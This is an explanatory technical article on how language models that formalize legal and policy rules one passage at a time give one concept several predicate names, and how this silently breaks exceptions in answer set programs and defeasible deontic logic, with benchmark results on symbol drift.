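# Inconsistent predicate names when language models formalize rules one at a time

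## Rules, predicates and translating one rule at a time

A language model can translate written rules, such as statutes, industry codes and company policies, into formulas of a formal logic. A program called a solver then works out what the rules require in a particular case. People often give the model one rule or short passage at a time, and its formulas tend to use different names for the same concept. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, where models formalized the complaint-handling rules of an Australian telecommunications code. The experts' version uses `resolvable15Days(X)` throughout, but most of the models changed the name from passage to passage, writing `resolveIn15Days(X)`, `resolvedBy15Days(X)` or `cannotResolveIn15Days(X)`.

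A reader can guess that the four names concern the same 15-day limit and that the last one states the opposite of the others. A solver matches symbols exactly, without interpreting their spelling, so it treats the four as unrelated.

The vocabulary of a rule set is the full list of symbols it uses, with what each one means and what it applies to. A vocabulary mismatch occurs when one concept has two or more symbols in the same rule set. *Are LLMs Stable Formal Logic Translators in Logical Reasoning* (2025) calls this "symbol drift". The harm a mismatch does depends on how the rules connect, and formal rules connect only through the symbols they share.

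### Predicates, arguments and atoms

A predicate is a symbol for a property or a relation. In `consented(R)`, the predicate is `consented` and its argument is R, which stands for whatever has the property. If R is a customer record, `consented(R)` means that the customer has agreed to the release of that record. A predicate's arity is the number of arguments it takes. `consented(R)` has arity one, and `consented(C,R)`, where C is the customer, has arity two.

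An argument can be a constant, which names one particular thing, or a variable, which stands for anything of the right sort. In clingo, a widely used solver, constants such as `r1` begin with a lower-case letter and variables such as `R` with a capital. A predicate whose arguments are all constants forms an atom, such as `consented(r1)`, which is the smallest statement a solver can mark as true. Logic programmers also use "atom" for `consented(R)`, which still contains a variable, and papers on defeasible deontic logic use the word for the predicate itself.

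In clingo, arity is by design part of a predicate's identity. Lifschitz (2019), in *Answer Set Programming*, gives a program of three facts, `p`, `p(a)` and `p(a,b)`. Programmers refer to the three predicates as p/0, p/1 and p/2, and if they tell clingo to display only p/0 and p/2, it leaves out `p(a)`. Lifschitz's shorter tutorial, *Programming with CLINGO*, uses fac/2 for the relation between a number and its factorial and fac/1 for the property of being a factorial, both in one program. So a rule set that has `consented` with one argument in one place and two in another is legal in clingo, but DLVSystem's *DLV User Manual* requires each predicate to keep a constant arity.

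Predicate names are for the human reader's benefit. Replacing `consented` with `p17` in every rule and fact would leave each conclusion unchanged, apart from the new label. The solver only needs a concept to be written as the same string, with the same number of arguments, wherever it appears.

### "Unless" in answer set programming

Written rules are full of exceptions. Suppose a policy forbids a company to disclose a customer's record unless the customer has consented. Answer set programming (ASP) is a logic programming language in which a rule can hold by default, until the program derives an exception. The policy takes two lines:

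```
must_not_disclose(R) :- record(R), not consented(R).
consented(R) :- signed_form(R).
```

The sign `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and". The conclusion is to the left of `:-` and the conditions are to the right. Under the first line, the company must not disclose R if R is a record and the solver cannot derive that the customer consented. Under the second, a signed form counts as consent.

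Here `not` is default negation, which is true of an atom whenever the solver cannot derive that atom. Lifschitz suggests reading it as "there is no evidence that", which is weaker than an ordinary denial. The prohibition applies if the customer refused, and also if the customer signed but nobody entered the form.

We now add the facts `record(r1)`, `record(r2)` and `signed_form(r2)`. The solver first substitutes the constants for the variables, a step called grounding, which gives one copy of each rule for `r1` and one for `r2`. It derives `consented(r2)` from the signed form, so the prohibition does not apply to `r2`. It cannot derive consent for `r1`, so it concludes `must_not_disclose(r1)`. Its output is an answer set, which here contains the three facts and these two conclusions. Potassco's *Basics*, part of the guide to the University of Potsdam's ASP tools, defines an answer set as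 a set of atoms that satisfies every rule of the program, where each atom has a non-circular derivation.

A program can have several answer sets or none, though a written policy should usually determine the outcome of a fully described case. *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules* (Nair, Lipka and Daly, 2026) encoded four policies in ASP, and three of them gave exactly one answer set for every test query. The fourth, an airline's baggage policy, didn't specify which of a passenger's bags travels free, so a query could have up to three answer sets.

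If someone later adds the fact `signed_form(r1)`, the prohibition on `r1` disappears from the answer set. This can't happen in ordinary first-order logic, where a new fact can add conclusions but never cancel one. The difference matters in practice. Ishay and Lee (2026), in *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, had five language models write programs for a benchmark of defaults and exceptions. On questions about what holds in every answer set, the models averaged 92.9% when they wrote ASP and 35.8% when they wrote for a solver based on ordinary logic, which is roughly what guessing would give.

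### "Unless" in defeasible deontic logic

Defeasible deontic logic (DDL) deals in obligations, prohibitions and permissions, and lets one rule override another. The disclosure policy becomes a pair of labelled rules:

```
r1: record(R) => [F] disclose(R)
r2: record(R), consented(R) => [P] disclose(R)
```

Each rule has a label, some premises and a conclusion. The arrow means that the conclusion normally follows from the premises, unless there is a good enough reason to the contrary. The deontic operators mark the conclusion as forbidden [F], permitted [P] or obligatory [O]. Forbidding an act is the same as requiring people not to do it, so some coders would write the conclusion of `r1` as `[O] -disclose(R)`, where the minus sign means "not".

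When a customer has consented, both rules apply and reach opposite conclusions. The superiority relation settles such cases by listing pairs of rules and which rule in each pair wins. Here it would contain `r2 > r1`. It applies only to conflicting rules, which *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012) defines as rules with complementary conclusions, meaning that one is the negation of the other.

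In DDL, the solver can establish a conclusion only if there is a rule for it whose premises hold. Every rule for the opposite conclusion must also either fail to apply or lose to a stronger rule that does apply. When a record has consent, `r2` applies and beats `r1`, so the company may disclose it. Otherwise, `r2` does not apply and the prohibition stands.

*An Experimental Analysis of the Legal Coding Process* (Cristani, Governatori and colleagues, 2025) gives a traffic example with the same structure, in which one rule forbids U-turns at traffic lights and another permits them where a sign allows them. In the paper's version of the logic, an explicit permission already counts as an exception, so when it applies it blocks the prohibition unless a stronger obligation rule defeats it.

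The two logics put the exception in different places. In the ASP program, the general rule includes a condition about consent, so both lines must use the same symbol for it, `consented`. In the DDL version, `r1` has no consent condition. The rules are connected through their conclusions, so both must use `disclose`, though `consented` must still match the facts. The superiority pair cannot connect them because it refers to the rules by label, not by predicate.

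### From a document to a rule set

The usual pipeline has four steps. A person or program splits the document into passages. A model receives each passage in turn, with instructions about the output format and perhaps a few worked examples, and returns one or more formulas. A script collects the formulas in a single file. The solver then runs on that file together with the facts of a case. In rule-by-rule translation, each call to the model contains one rule or short passage, without the formal versions of the others.

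The number of calls grows quickly. *PolicyKG* (2026) describes a pipeline that turns institutional policies into machine-checkable constraints. Its first stage split 81 pages from five documents into 1,663 sentences. In *Executable Governance for AI*, Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025) extracted 522 rules from 276 candidate passages in four sources, including the EU AI Act and the US health-privacy rule. Removing duplicates left 427. Neither system writes ASP or DDL, but both face the same choice about where to divide the text.

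Datla and colleagues compared three ways of splitting the text. Single sentences produced the fewest duplicates, but the resulting rules were incomplete whenever a clause relied on qualifiers in the surrounding text. Adding neighbouring sentences to each target sentence helped, but the passages then overlapped, which led the model to restate similar rules. The team chose paragraphs, which keep a clause together with neighbouring qualifiers but not with an exception three sections later.

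Horner and colleagues split long legal provisions so that the models would not overlook details. Single articles of the Australian telecommunications code run to four or five pages, which by their account is about as much as an experienced human coder can formalize in a day. Error counts reported by Ishay and Lee give some indirect support to the worry about omissions. Reasoning models left out 46 constraints when given no ASP manual, 66 when the prompt included a 22,000-token summary of the manual, and 32 when it included a version one-eighth as long. The added text was a programming reference and not a law, so the result only suggests that a long prompt can cause models to miss details of a problem.

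Cutting the text into passages also lets the model calls run at the same time, since they do not depend on each other. After an amendment, only the changed passage needs a new translation. Auditing gets simpler too, as in *PolicyKG*, which links every sentence to its place in the source document.

Rules do not have to be translated one at a time. Ishay and Lee give the model the complete problem, run the program it writes, and return the solver's output so the model can correct the program. Nair and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 translate each policy in one step. Their prompts containing the full policy text averaged from under 500 tokens for a workplace-conduct policy to about 22,000 for basketball salary rules, which a current model can easily take in. Even so, they warn that such a translation may not cover the whole policy, and some of theirs had known gaps.

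A single translation call does not by itself solve the naming problem. In Nair and colleagues' design, a separate model extracts the facts from each user's question, and those facts must reach the solver under the names the policy program already uses. The translation step therefore produces a schema describing the facts the program expects, along with a mapping from those facts to atoms. The model that extracts the facts works from the schema and never reads the policy.

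A model translating passage 40 of a long document has no such guide unless someone supplies one. It has no record that passage 12 already introduced `consented(R)`, or of the number and order of the predicate's arguments. It has only the wording of the current passage, and drafters vary their wording. "With the customer's consent" might become `consented(R)`, while "where the customer has agreed in writing" becomes `agreedInWriting(C,R)`. Each formula may be a fair translation of its own sentence. The fault is the mismatch between the two, so a reviewer who checks them one by one would have little reason to reject either.

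Predicate names are even less consistent when rules come from several sources. *NL2UNIFOL* (Magnini, Liga and Pasetto, 2026) works towards a machine-ethics system that takes norms from different people and institutions. Contributors use different terms for the same idea, such as "customer" and "client", or "is employed by" and "works for". The paper argues that if a model translates each norm independently, a reasoning engine cannot relate the norms to each other.

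People who encode law by hand had this problem before language models were used for the task. A large body of norms is too much for one person, and Cristani and colleagues warn that members of a team may choose different terms for the same concept, and that even a coder working alone can forget to standardise synonyms. Horner and colleagues cite an experiment in which three experienced coders, working separately on the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act, rarely chose the same terms. Human coders can at least check a colleague's file or remember their earlier choices, whereas a model that starts afresh with every passage has only the names in its prompt.

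## How a mismatched name disconnects a rule from its exception

Suppose a hospital has an assistant that answers requests for patient records, and the assistant consults a rule set before it releases anything. The policy forbids staff to disclose a record unless the patient has consented. With one vocabulary throughout, it needs two rules:

```
forbidden(disclose(R)) :- record(R), not permitted(disclose(R)).
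permitted(disclose(R)) :- record(R), consented(R).
```

The company policy in the previous section tested for consent inside the prohibition. Here the exception is a separate rule with its own conclusion, and the prohibition tests for that conclusion. This suits a long policy because someone can add another ground for disclosure, such as a medical emergency, by writing one more rule that concludes `permitted(disclose(R))`, without changing the prohibition. It works only if every such rule has exactly that conclusion.

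`disclose(R)` is a functional term here, not an atom. *ASP CORE 2.03*, a standard for the input language of ASP solvers, uses "functional term" for a function name with its arguments in parentheses. This one names the act of disclosing record R, much as the constant `rec1` names a record. The solver matches function names as strictly as predicate names, so they belong to the vocabulary too.

For a single record without consent, the answer set is:

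```
record(rec1)  forbidden(disclose(rec1))
```

Adding the fact `consented(rec1)` changes it to:

```
record(rec1)  consented(rec1)  permitted(disclose(rec1))
```

The definition of an answer set explains why the prohibition disappears. *Splitting a Logic Program Revisited* (Ji, Wan and colleagues, 2015) defines it through a test on a candidate set of atoms. The test deletes every rule that contains `not p` for some p in the candidate, then removes the remaining `not` conditions from the other rules. The candidate is an answer set if it is a minimal set of atoms that satisfies what is left. With consent, the candidate contains `permitted(disclose(rec1))`, so the test deletes the prohibition rule, and the remaining rule and facts yield exactly the candidate. A candidate with the prohibition in place of the permission fails, because the consent rule would still produce the permission.

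### Three ways to break the program

Now suppose a model translates the consent passage on its own, and the drafter happened to write that staff "are allowed to share" a record if the patient agrees. The rule set becomes:

```
forbidden(disclose(R)) :- record(R), not permitted(disclose(R)).
allowed(share(R)) :- record(R), consented(R).
```

With the same two facts, the answer set is:

```
record(rec1)  consented(rec1)  allowed(share(rec1))  forbidden(disclose(rec1))
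```

The patient has consented and the prohibition stands. No rule or fact concludes `permitted(disclose(rec1))`, so `not permitted(disclose(rec1))` is true whatever the patient signs. The prohibition has become equivalent to a rule with no exception at all:

```
forbidden(disclose(R)) :- record(R).
```

The consent rule uses `allowed` instead of `permitted` and `share` instead of `disclose`, and either mismatch alone would disconnect it from the prohibition. If a reviewer corrects only the predicate, the solver derives `permitted(share(rec1))`, which still doesn't match the atom that the prohibition tests for. The two rules would then remain disconnected even though both use `permitted` with the same arity.

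The next version adds withdrawal of consent. One passage says that the permission holds unless the patient has withdrawn consent, and another, perhaps in a section on paperwork, explains what counts as revoking it:

```
forbidden(disclose(R)) :- record(R), not permitted(disclose(R)).
permitted(disclose(R)) :- record(R), consented(R), not withdrawn(R).
consent_revoked(P,R) :- revocation_form(P,R).
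```

Here `revocation_form(P,R)` means that patient P signed a form revoking consent for record R. Ana consented to the release of her record and later signed the form. The answer set is:

```
record(rec1)  consented(rec1)  revocation_form(ana,rec1)
consent_revoked(ana,rec1)  permitted(disclose(rec1))
```

The permission survives, although it should have lapsed. Had the last rule read `withdrawn(R) :- revocation_form(P,R)`, the result would have been:

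```
record(rec1)  consented(rec1)  revocation_form(ana,rec1)
withdrawn(rec1)  forbidden(disclose(rec1))
```

A mismatch can also hide a conflict between two rules. Go back to the original pair and add a duty to disclose a record when the patient transfers to another hospital, a ban on sharing records that a court has sealed, and a check:

```
obliged(disclose(R)) :- record(R), transferred(R).
forbidden(share(R)) :- record(R), sealed(R).
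:- obliged(A), forbidden(A).
```

The last line, with nothing to the left of `:-`, is a constraint. It rules out any answer set in which all its conditions hold, so here no act may be both obligatory and forbidden. Take a record with consent that belongs to a transferred patient and that a court has sealed:

```
record(rec1)  consented(rec1)  transferred(rec1)  sealed(rec1)
permitted(disclose(rec1))  obliged(disclose(rec1))  forbidden(share(rec1))
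```

The constraint never fires, because no single value of A makes both of its conditions true. If the sealing rule's conclusion had been `forbidden(disclose(R))`, the program would have had no answer set, and the person building the rule set would have had to decide whether the transfer or the court order prevails.

### Which way the error goes

In each program, a rule lost its exception and therefore applies too often. In the consent example, which uses `allowed(share(R))`, that rule is a prohibition, so the hospital refuses to share the record even though the patient agrees, which is over-restrictive. In the withdrawal example, which uses `consent_revoked(P,R)`, the rule is a permission, so the hospital releases the record even after the patient withdraws consent, which is unsafe.

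In a longer chain of exceptions, the effect of a missing atom depends on how many uses of `not` lie between it and the prohibition. The error is towards refusal if the count is odd and towards release if it is even, at least where no atom depends on itself through `not` and the counts along all routes from the missing atom to the prohibition are all odd or all even. There is one `not` between `permitted(disclose(R))` and `forbidden(disclose(R))`, so losing the permission leaves the prohibition in place. There are two between `withdrawn(R)` and the prohibition, because withdrawal blocks the permission that would have blocked the prohibition, so losing `withdrawn(R)` removes the prohibition. The effect is also unsafe when there is no `not` at all. If a rule forbids disclosing anything that is a `therapy_note(R)` and the case facts call it `psychotherapy_record(R)`, the prohibition never arises.

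The count also depends on how the policy states its default. Some policies permit everything that no rule forbids:

```
permitted(disclose(R)) :- record(R), not forbidden(disclose(R)).
```

A misnamed prohibition then lets anyone who asks see the record. Starting from a prohibition is safer in this respect, but only for the first layer of exceptions, as the withdrawal example shows.

Over-restrictive errors can do serious harm too. If the misnamed exception covers emergencies, the assistant will withhold an unconscious patient's allergy information from the doctor treating them. Such errors are probably easier to discover, though, because someone wrongly refused information has a reason to complain, while a patient whose record was shared after a revocation may never find out.

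In the transfer example, the same answer set supports both releasing and withholding a record, depending on which act name the assistant looks up. If it looks up `disclose`, it finds a duty and a permission, and releases the record, which a court has sealed. If it looks up `share`, it finds a prohibition, and doesn't send the record to the new hospital.

Horner and colleagues found a real case of a condition that nothing could satisfy. The telecommunications code allows a supplier to close a complaint only with the consumer's consent or after complying with certain other clauses. The models wrote sensible atoms for that compliance, such as `clause8.2.1.c.complied(X)`, but didn't use them when they formalized those clauses. No rule could establish compliance, so a supplier that had done everything the code required still wouldn't have been permitted to close the complaint on that ground.

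### Why no error message appears

All of the broken programs are valid ASP. The language allows atoms that no rule can derive, and default negation exists to handle atoms for which there is no evidence. It is also normal that no rule concludes `record(R)` or `consented(R)`, because the facts of each case supply them. The solver cannot determine from the program alone whether another rule was meant to derive `withdrawn(R)` or the case facts will supply it. clingo may print a note about an atom that appears in no conclusion, but it can print the same note when a case lacks a fact.

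The transfer example is worse in this respect. The only sign of a conflict would have been that the program had no answer set, but the mismatch gives it one, so the broken program's result is more reassuring than the correct program's.

This limits what a model can learn from running its own program. When Ishay and Lee let four reasoning models revise their logic puzzle programs using the solver's output, the number of programs that failed to compile fell from 360 to 18. The number that ran but produced a wrong answer set rose from 117 to 127, about half of all remaining errors. Ishay and Lee suggest that fixing the syntax errors exposed other faults they had hidden. The counts cover every kind of logical error, not just naming errors, but they show that errors that stop the program are much easier to repair.

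A wrong answer set at least contains something to compare with the original text, as they also point out. Anyone who reads `allowed(share(rec1))` beside `forbidden(disclose(rec1))` in a list of four atoms will be suspicious. A reader is much less likely to notice the pair among several hundred atoms, and the assistant can't notice it if it looks up only one of them. Models also miss errors. Across the full set of benchmarks, between 5% and 14% of the results that these four models accepted as correct were wrong, depending on the model, though all four are now more than a year old.

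### Name, arity and argument order

The withdrawal example has two faults at once, since `consent_revoked(P,R)` differs from `withdrawn(R)` in both name and arity. Suppose someone notices the name and changes the rule to conclude `withdrawn(P,R)`. The permission still survives, because the two rules give `withdrawn` different arities. It helps to separate the formal kinds of mismatch, because each needs its own repair:

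| Kind of mismatch | Atom the permission rule tests for | Atom the revocation rule derives | Same predicate in clingo? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | `withdrawn(rec1)` | `revoked(rec1)` | No |
| Arity | `withdrawn(rec1)` | `withdrawn(ana,rec1)` | No |
| Argument order | `withdrawn(ana,rec1)` | `withdrawn(rec1,ana)` | Yes |

Mismatches of name and arity leave a trace in the list of predicates, where a careful reader could find `withdrawn` and `revoked` side by side, or `withdrawn` listed twice. DLV would reject the arity mismatch outright. Swapped arguments leave no such trace:

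```
permitted(disclose(R)) :- record(R), consented(R), patient_of(P,R), not withdrawn(P,R).
withdrawn(R,P) :- revocation_form(P,R).
```

With the added fact `patient_of(ana,rec1)`, the permission rule tests for `withdrawn(ana,rec1)`, while the revocation rule derives `withdrawn(rec1,ana)`. Checking each symbol separately reveals no error, because both rules use the predicate `withdrawn` with two arguments, and the rest of the program uses the constants `ana` and `rec1` correctly. The program doesn't specify that the patient comes first. The variable names P and R hint at the order to a human reader, but they have no meaning outside their own rule, and another coder might have used X and Y.

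In this example the swap only disconnects the rules, because a record can't be a patient. When both arguments are things of the same sort, the swapped atom also means something, and the solver can draw a false conclusion from it. Suppose that a guardian may consent for a patient:

```
consented(R) :- patient_of(P,R), guardian(G,P), signed(G,R).
```

In this rule, `guardian(G,P)` means "G is the guardian of P". Ana has a nine-year-old son, Leo, and the model that extracts the facts writes `guardian(leo,ana)` to mean "Leo's guardian is Ana". If Leo signs the form for his mother's record, the solver concludes that the record has consent, and the hospital may release it. Ana's signature on Leo's record does not establish consent.

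### The consent example in defeasible deontic logic

In DDL, the hospital policy looks like the company policy in the previous section, except that the prohibition appears as an obligation not to disclose, which is the form that the logic's proof conditions use:

```
r1: record(R) => [O] -disclose(R)
r2: record(R), consented(R) => [P] disclose(R)
r2 > r1
```

The operators [O], [P] and [F] are part of the formal language, so a model cannot call a permission `allowed` in one rule and `permitted` in another, but it can still give the same act a different name in each rule.

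A proof condition states what a solver must establish before drawing a conclusion. Cristani and colleagues set two requirements for proving an obligation. The obligatory literal l is an atom or its negation, and its complement ~l is the same atom with the opposite sign.

1. Some obligation rule for l applies.
2. Every obligation or permission rule for ~l is either discarded, because one of its premises fails, or weaker than some obligation rule for l that applies.

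Suppose l is `-disclose(rec1)`, where `rec1` is a record with consent. Rule `r1` applies, so the first requirement holds. Rule `r2` supports the complement, `disclose(rec1)`, and both of its premises are facts, so the solver cannot discard it. No stronger rule opposes disclosure, so the proof of the prohibition fails.

To prove the permission, the solver needs a permission rule that applies and, for every applicable obligation to the contrary, a stronger rule that supports the permission. The superiority pair `r2 > r1` makes `r2` that stronger rule. Under the conditions in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, `r2` would still block the prohibition without this pair, but the solver could not establish an explicit permission to disclose.

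Now let the second rule name the act differently:

```
r1: record(R) => [O] -disclose(R)
r2: record(R), consented(R) => [P] share(R)
r2 > r1
```

The solver again tries to prove `-disclose(rec1)` as an obligation. Rule `r1` applies as before. The solver then checks the rules for `disclose(rec1)` and finds none, so any requirement on all of them is automatically met and the prohibition holds. The solver also proves that sharing the record is permitted, since no rule forbids it.

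The pair `r2 > r1` is still in the theory, but it has no effect because the two conclusions are no longer complementary. In *Representation Results for Defeasible Logic*, Antoniou, Billington and colleagues say that a superiority statement between rules whose conclusions are not complementary "has no effect on the proof theory". Their definition of a well-formed theory excludes such statements. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions* places no restriction on the superiority relation, so it allows them. A reviewer can also mistake `r2 > r1` for proof that somebody has dealt with the exception.

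The paper encodes section 29 of Australia's National Consumer Credit Protection Act, which forbids credit activity without a licence. One rule forbids `CreditActivity` and adds a civil penalty of 2,000 units for a breach. Another permits `CreditActivity` for licence holders and is set to override the prohibition. If a model had called the permitted act `ProvideCredit`, the prohibition would also apply to licensed lenders, and the solver would conclude that a licensed lender engaging in credit activity was in breach and owed the penalty.

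A mismatched name in a premise breaks a DDL theory in another way. Suppose a third rule, superior to `r2`, forbids disclosure if `withdrawn(R)` holds. If the rest of the theory establishes only `consent_revoked(P,R)`, the solver discards the third rule because its premise can't be proved, and the permission still holds, as it did in the ASP version.

The transfer example comes out differently in DDL. If one rule makes disclosure obligatory, another forbids it, and neither rule is superior, the solver proves neither the obligation nor the prohibition. The paper also proves that no act can be both obligatory and forbidden, as long as the superiority relation has no cycles and the facts do not conflict. But if one rule uses `disclose` and the other uses `share`, the solver proves both the obligation and the prohibition. This doesn't violate the guarantee, which covers only a literal and its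 exact complement, but it leaves the hospital under both instructions.

### Parts of a program that share no predicates

In the consent example, a mismatched name disconnects one rule. A result about ASP covers the extreme case, in which two parts of a rule set share no vocabulary. It follows from the splitting set theorem, which Lifschitz and Turner (1994) proved in *Splitting a Logic Program* as a way to simplify computing answer sets.

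A set U of atoms is a splitting set of a program if every rule with a conclusion in U has all its other atoms in U. The rules with conclusions in U form the bottom of the program, and the remaining rules form the top. One can then solve the program in two steps. The first step is to find an answer set X of the bottom. The second is to simplify the top, by deleting every rule with a condition on U that X fails to meet and removing the conditions on U that X does meet, and then to find an answer set Y of what remains. According to the theorem, the answer sets of the whole program are exactly the unions of X and Y this procedure can produce.

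**Theorem.** Let P1 and P2 be two parts of an ASP program that share no predicates. A set S is an answer set of the whole program if and only if S is the union of an answer set of P1 and an answer set of P2.

*Proof.* Let U be the set of all atoms formed with the predicates of P1. A rule with a conclusion in U must belong to P1, so its other atoms are in U too. U is therefore a splitting set, with P1 as the bottom and P2 as the top. No rule in P2 contains an atom from U, so simplifying P2 with any answer set of P1 leaves it unchanged. Y can therefore be any answer set of P2, and the result follows from the splitting set theorem.

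A constraint has no conclusion to place in either part, but Ji and colleagues treat it as shorthand for a rule of the form `f :- not f, ...`, where f is a new atom that goes with the part containing the constraint. The splitting set theorem applies to programs after grounding, when constants from one part could replace variables in the other. This does no harm, because Potassco requires every variable to receive a value within its own rule, and a constant from the other part satisfies none of that rule's conditions. Both parts may mention `rec1`, since a shared constant doesn't make two atoms the same.

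If P1 has three answer sets and P2 has two, the whole program has six. In a policy, each part usually has one, and the answer set of the whole program combines their conclusions. Adding P2 can't remove any conclusion of P1. An exception has to remove a conclusion, so no rule in P2 can act as an exception to a rule in P1, even if the original text makes it one. The hospital's rule on consent therefore has no effect on the conclusions about patient records. P2 can affect P1 only by having no answer set, because then the whole program has none either. A contradiction in the hospital's parking rules, for example, could leave the assistant without an answer about patient records.

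DDL has a similar property. A proof uses only the rules for a literal, the rules for its complement and whatever bears on their premises, so a part of a theory that shares no literals with the other parts cannot affect them.

Real rule sets overlap to some extent, if only because their rules draw on the same case facts. The two rules in the broken consent example both use `record`, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. But the facts themselves form a splitting set. Once the solver has used them to simplify the rest, this is what remains:

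```
forbidden(disclose(rec1)) :- not permitted(disclose(rec1)).
allowed(share(rec1)).
```

The two lines have no atom in common, so the theorem applies to them. Neither rule can affect the other's conclusions, even though both are about the same record. The proof only requires the atoms to differ, so it would also hold if the second line were `permitted(share(rec1))`.

If one part derives an atom that the other tests for, the first affects the second only through the atoms they share. A correctly named exception works this way. If each part derives atoms that the other uses, it may be impossible to separate them. Ji and colleagues note that many programs have no splitting sets except the empty set and the set of all atoms.

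With partial overlap, some exceptions in a rule set work and others fail. Suppose the emergency rule concludes `permitted(disclose(R))` and the consent rule concludes `allowed(share(R))`. The assistant answers correctly when tested with an emergency, or with neither an emergency nor consent. It answers incorrectly only when a patient has consented and there is no emergency.

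## How often models give one concept several names, and what triggers it

Language models seldom give a concept two names when a text always uses the same words for it, but they often do when the wording varies. *Are LLMs Stable Formal Logic Translators in Logical Reasoning* provides the best evidence. Its benchmark, SoLT, rewrites existing logic problems so that a repeated concept appears in different words, then compares how well models translate the original and rewritten versions.

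Each problem has premises in English and a question, such as whether a conclusion follows from them. The model translates the whole problem into formal logic, and a solver works out the answer. SoLT uses 130 problems from the expert-written dataset FOLIO, 500 from ProofWriter, and 200 each from ProntoQA, ProverQA and a set of constraint puzzles called Deduction. In their original form, these datasets barely test whether a model names concepts consistently. Many of their problems come from templates that use the same phrase each time a concept appears, so a model can stay consistent by copying the phrase.

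### How SoLT varies the wording

The rewriting starts with every expression that occurs at least twice in a problem. A program looks up synonyms for single words in WordNet, a lexical database, and alternatives for short phrases in PPDB, a paraphrase database. A language model rewords sentences, for example by changing active voice to passive.

A filter then discards versions whose meaning differs too much from the original. It uses an embedding model, which converts sentences with similar meanings into similar vectors. The filter keeps a rewritten sentence if the cosine similarity between its vector and the original's is at least 0.90, where 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. Finally, a language model picks one of the remaining versions of each sentence, favoring combinations that use different expressions for the same concept.

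Two sentences can have high embedding similarity and still differ in a detail that matters to the logic, so three annotators with PhD-level expertise compared 100 pairs of original and rewritten problems from each dataset. They rated on a five-point scale whether the rewritten version was clear and preserved the meaning, reasoning and answer. Average ratings ranged from 4.3 for Deduction to 4.9 for ProntoQA and ProofWriter. In a separate test, people answered 188 of 200 rewritten questions correctly, slightly fewer than with the originals. If models do much worse on the rewritten problems, faulty rewriting is therefore unlikely to be the main reason.

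### The Symbol Dispersion Score

The paper measures naming with the Symbol Dispersion Score (SDS), the average number of surplus symbols per concept. If V is the set of concepts and f(v) is the set of symbols that the model used for concept v, then:

```
SDS = (1/|V|) × Σ (|f(v)| − 1)      summing over every v in V
```

Suppose a model translates the hospital policy using `record` for records, `consented` for consent, and both `disclose` and `share` for disclosure. The three concepts have 0, 0 and 1 surplus symbols, so the SDS is (0 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.33. In the previous section, that one surplus symbol was enough to disconnect the consent rule from the prohibition.

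An SDS of zero means that every concept has exactly one symbol, as long as the model left no concept out. An omitted concept would contribute −1 and could cancel out a duplicate elsewhere. The score also doesn't detect swapped arguments, since the symbol is the same, or the use of one symbol for two different concepts.

Computing the score requires knowing which expressions mean the same thing. This is known for SoLT because its own rewriting produced the variants. GPT-4 matched each expression to its symbol in the translation, and people checked the matches. For an ordinary policy, someone would first have to group the expressions by hand, which may be why few studies report a comparable figure.

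### Results before and after rewriting

The main experiments tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, with five worked examples in each prompt. The paper also includes tests of the much smaller Llama-3-8B. ProofWriter appears twice in the results because it was run with both Prover9, a theorem prover for first-order logic, and PyKE, a rule engine. FOLIO and ProverQA used Prover9, ProntoQA used PyKE, and Deduction used a constraint solver. The table gives the results for GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, with the original problems first and the rewritten ones second.

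| Task | GPT-4 accuracy (%) | GPT-4 SDS | DeepSeek-V3 accuracy (%) | DeepSeek-V3 SDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 73.83 → 44.17 | 0.02 → 0.34 | 72.45 → 22.12 | 0.05 → 0.50 |
| ProverQA | 86.84 → 58.19 | 0.01 → 0.40 | 85.83 → 50.86 | 0.05 → 0.49 |
| ProntoQA | 90.50 → 46.39 | 0.06 → 0.46 | 87.83 → 57.19 | 0.07 → 0.49 |
| Deduction | 95.99 → 71.98 | 0.00 → 0.59 | 89.63 → 59.06 | 0.00 → 0.79 |
| ProofWriter, Prover9 | 95.48 → 65.38 | 0.01 → 0.30 | 99.17 → 53.01 | 0.00 → 0.35 |
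| ProofWriter, PyKE | 83.38 → 58.80 | 0.01 → 0.38 | 82.81 → 50.67 | 0.01 → 0.44 |

GPT-4's average accuracy over the six tasks fell from 88% to 57%. (The paper's text gives an overall fall from 0.51 to 0.24, which doesn't match its table.) On the rewritten problems, GPT-4 used 30 to 59 surplus symbols per hundred concepts, compared with at most six before the rewriting. Llama-3-8B did worse, with an SDS of 0.78 on rewritten FOLIO.

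Even a problem's original wording can cause some inconsistency in predicate names. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) lists using different predicates for the same concept among the common translation errors on FOLIO, whose language is richer than that of the generated datasets. In one example problem, "referee observer" became more than one predicate.

Accuracy didn't fall furthest on the tasks with the most surplus symbols. GPT-4 had its highest SDS, 0.59, on Deduction, where its accuracy fell least, by 24 points. On ProntoQA its SDS was 0.46 and its accuracy fell by 44 points. This fits the mechanism in the previous section, where a second name does harm only if some rule needed the first one.

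Most of the extra errors were wrong answers from programs that ran without crashing. Rewriting sharply increased these, but on most tasks it barely changed the paper's other two categories of GPT-4 failure, formulas that the solver couldn't parse and programs that crashed. Deduction was the exception. It had more crashes because its solver requires the program to define every variable before using it, so a program that used a second name for an existing variable stopped. clingo doesn't require programs to define predicates before using them.

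Inconsistent naming accounts for much, but not all, of the lost accuracy. In a manual comparison of errors on the rewritten ProofWriter problems before and after applying MenTaL, the paper's method of keeping a table of names during translation, about half of the errors disappeared because the names had become consistent. Most of the rest had other causes, such as mistranslated logical relations. An instruction to use one symbol per concept, with examples, made no significant difference to accuracy or SDS.

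### Which changes of wording matter most

Before building SoLT, its developers ran a pilot with GPT-4 in which they reworded problems by hand, making at most two changes to each. They compared four kinds of change, shown here with examples from the hospital policy:

| Change | Example | Average fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect reference | "the patient" becomes "she" or "the person concerned" | about 27 points |
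| Synonym | "consented" becomes "agreed" | about 22 points |
| Word class | "consented" becomes "gave consent" | about 13 points |
| Syntax | "staff disclosed the record" becomes "the record was disclosed by staff" | about 11 points |

The pilot measured accuracy, not SDS, but the developers inspected the translations and found that most failures came from inconsistent symbols, such as one for "student" and another for "the pupil".

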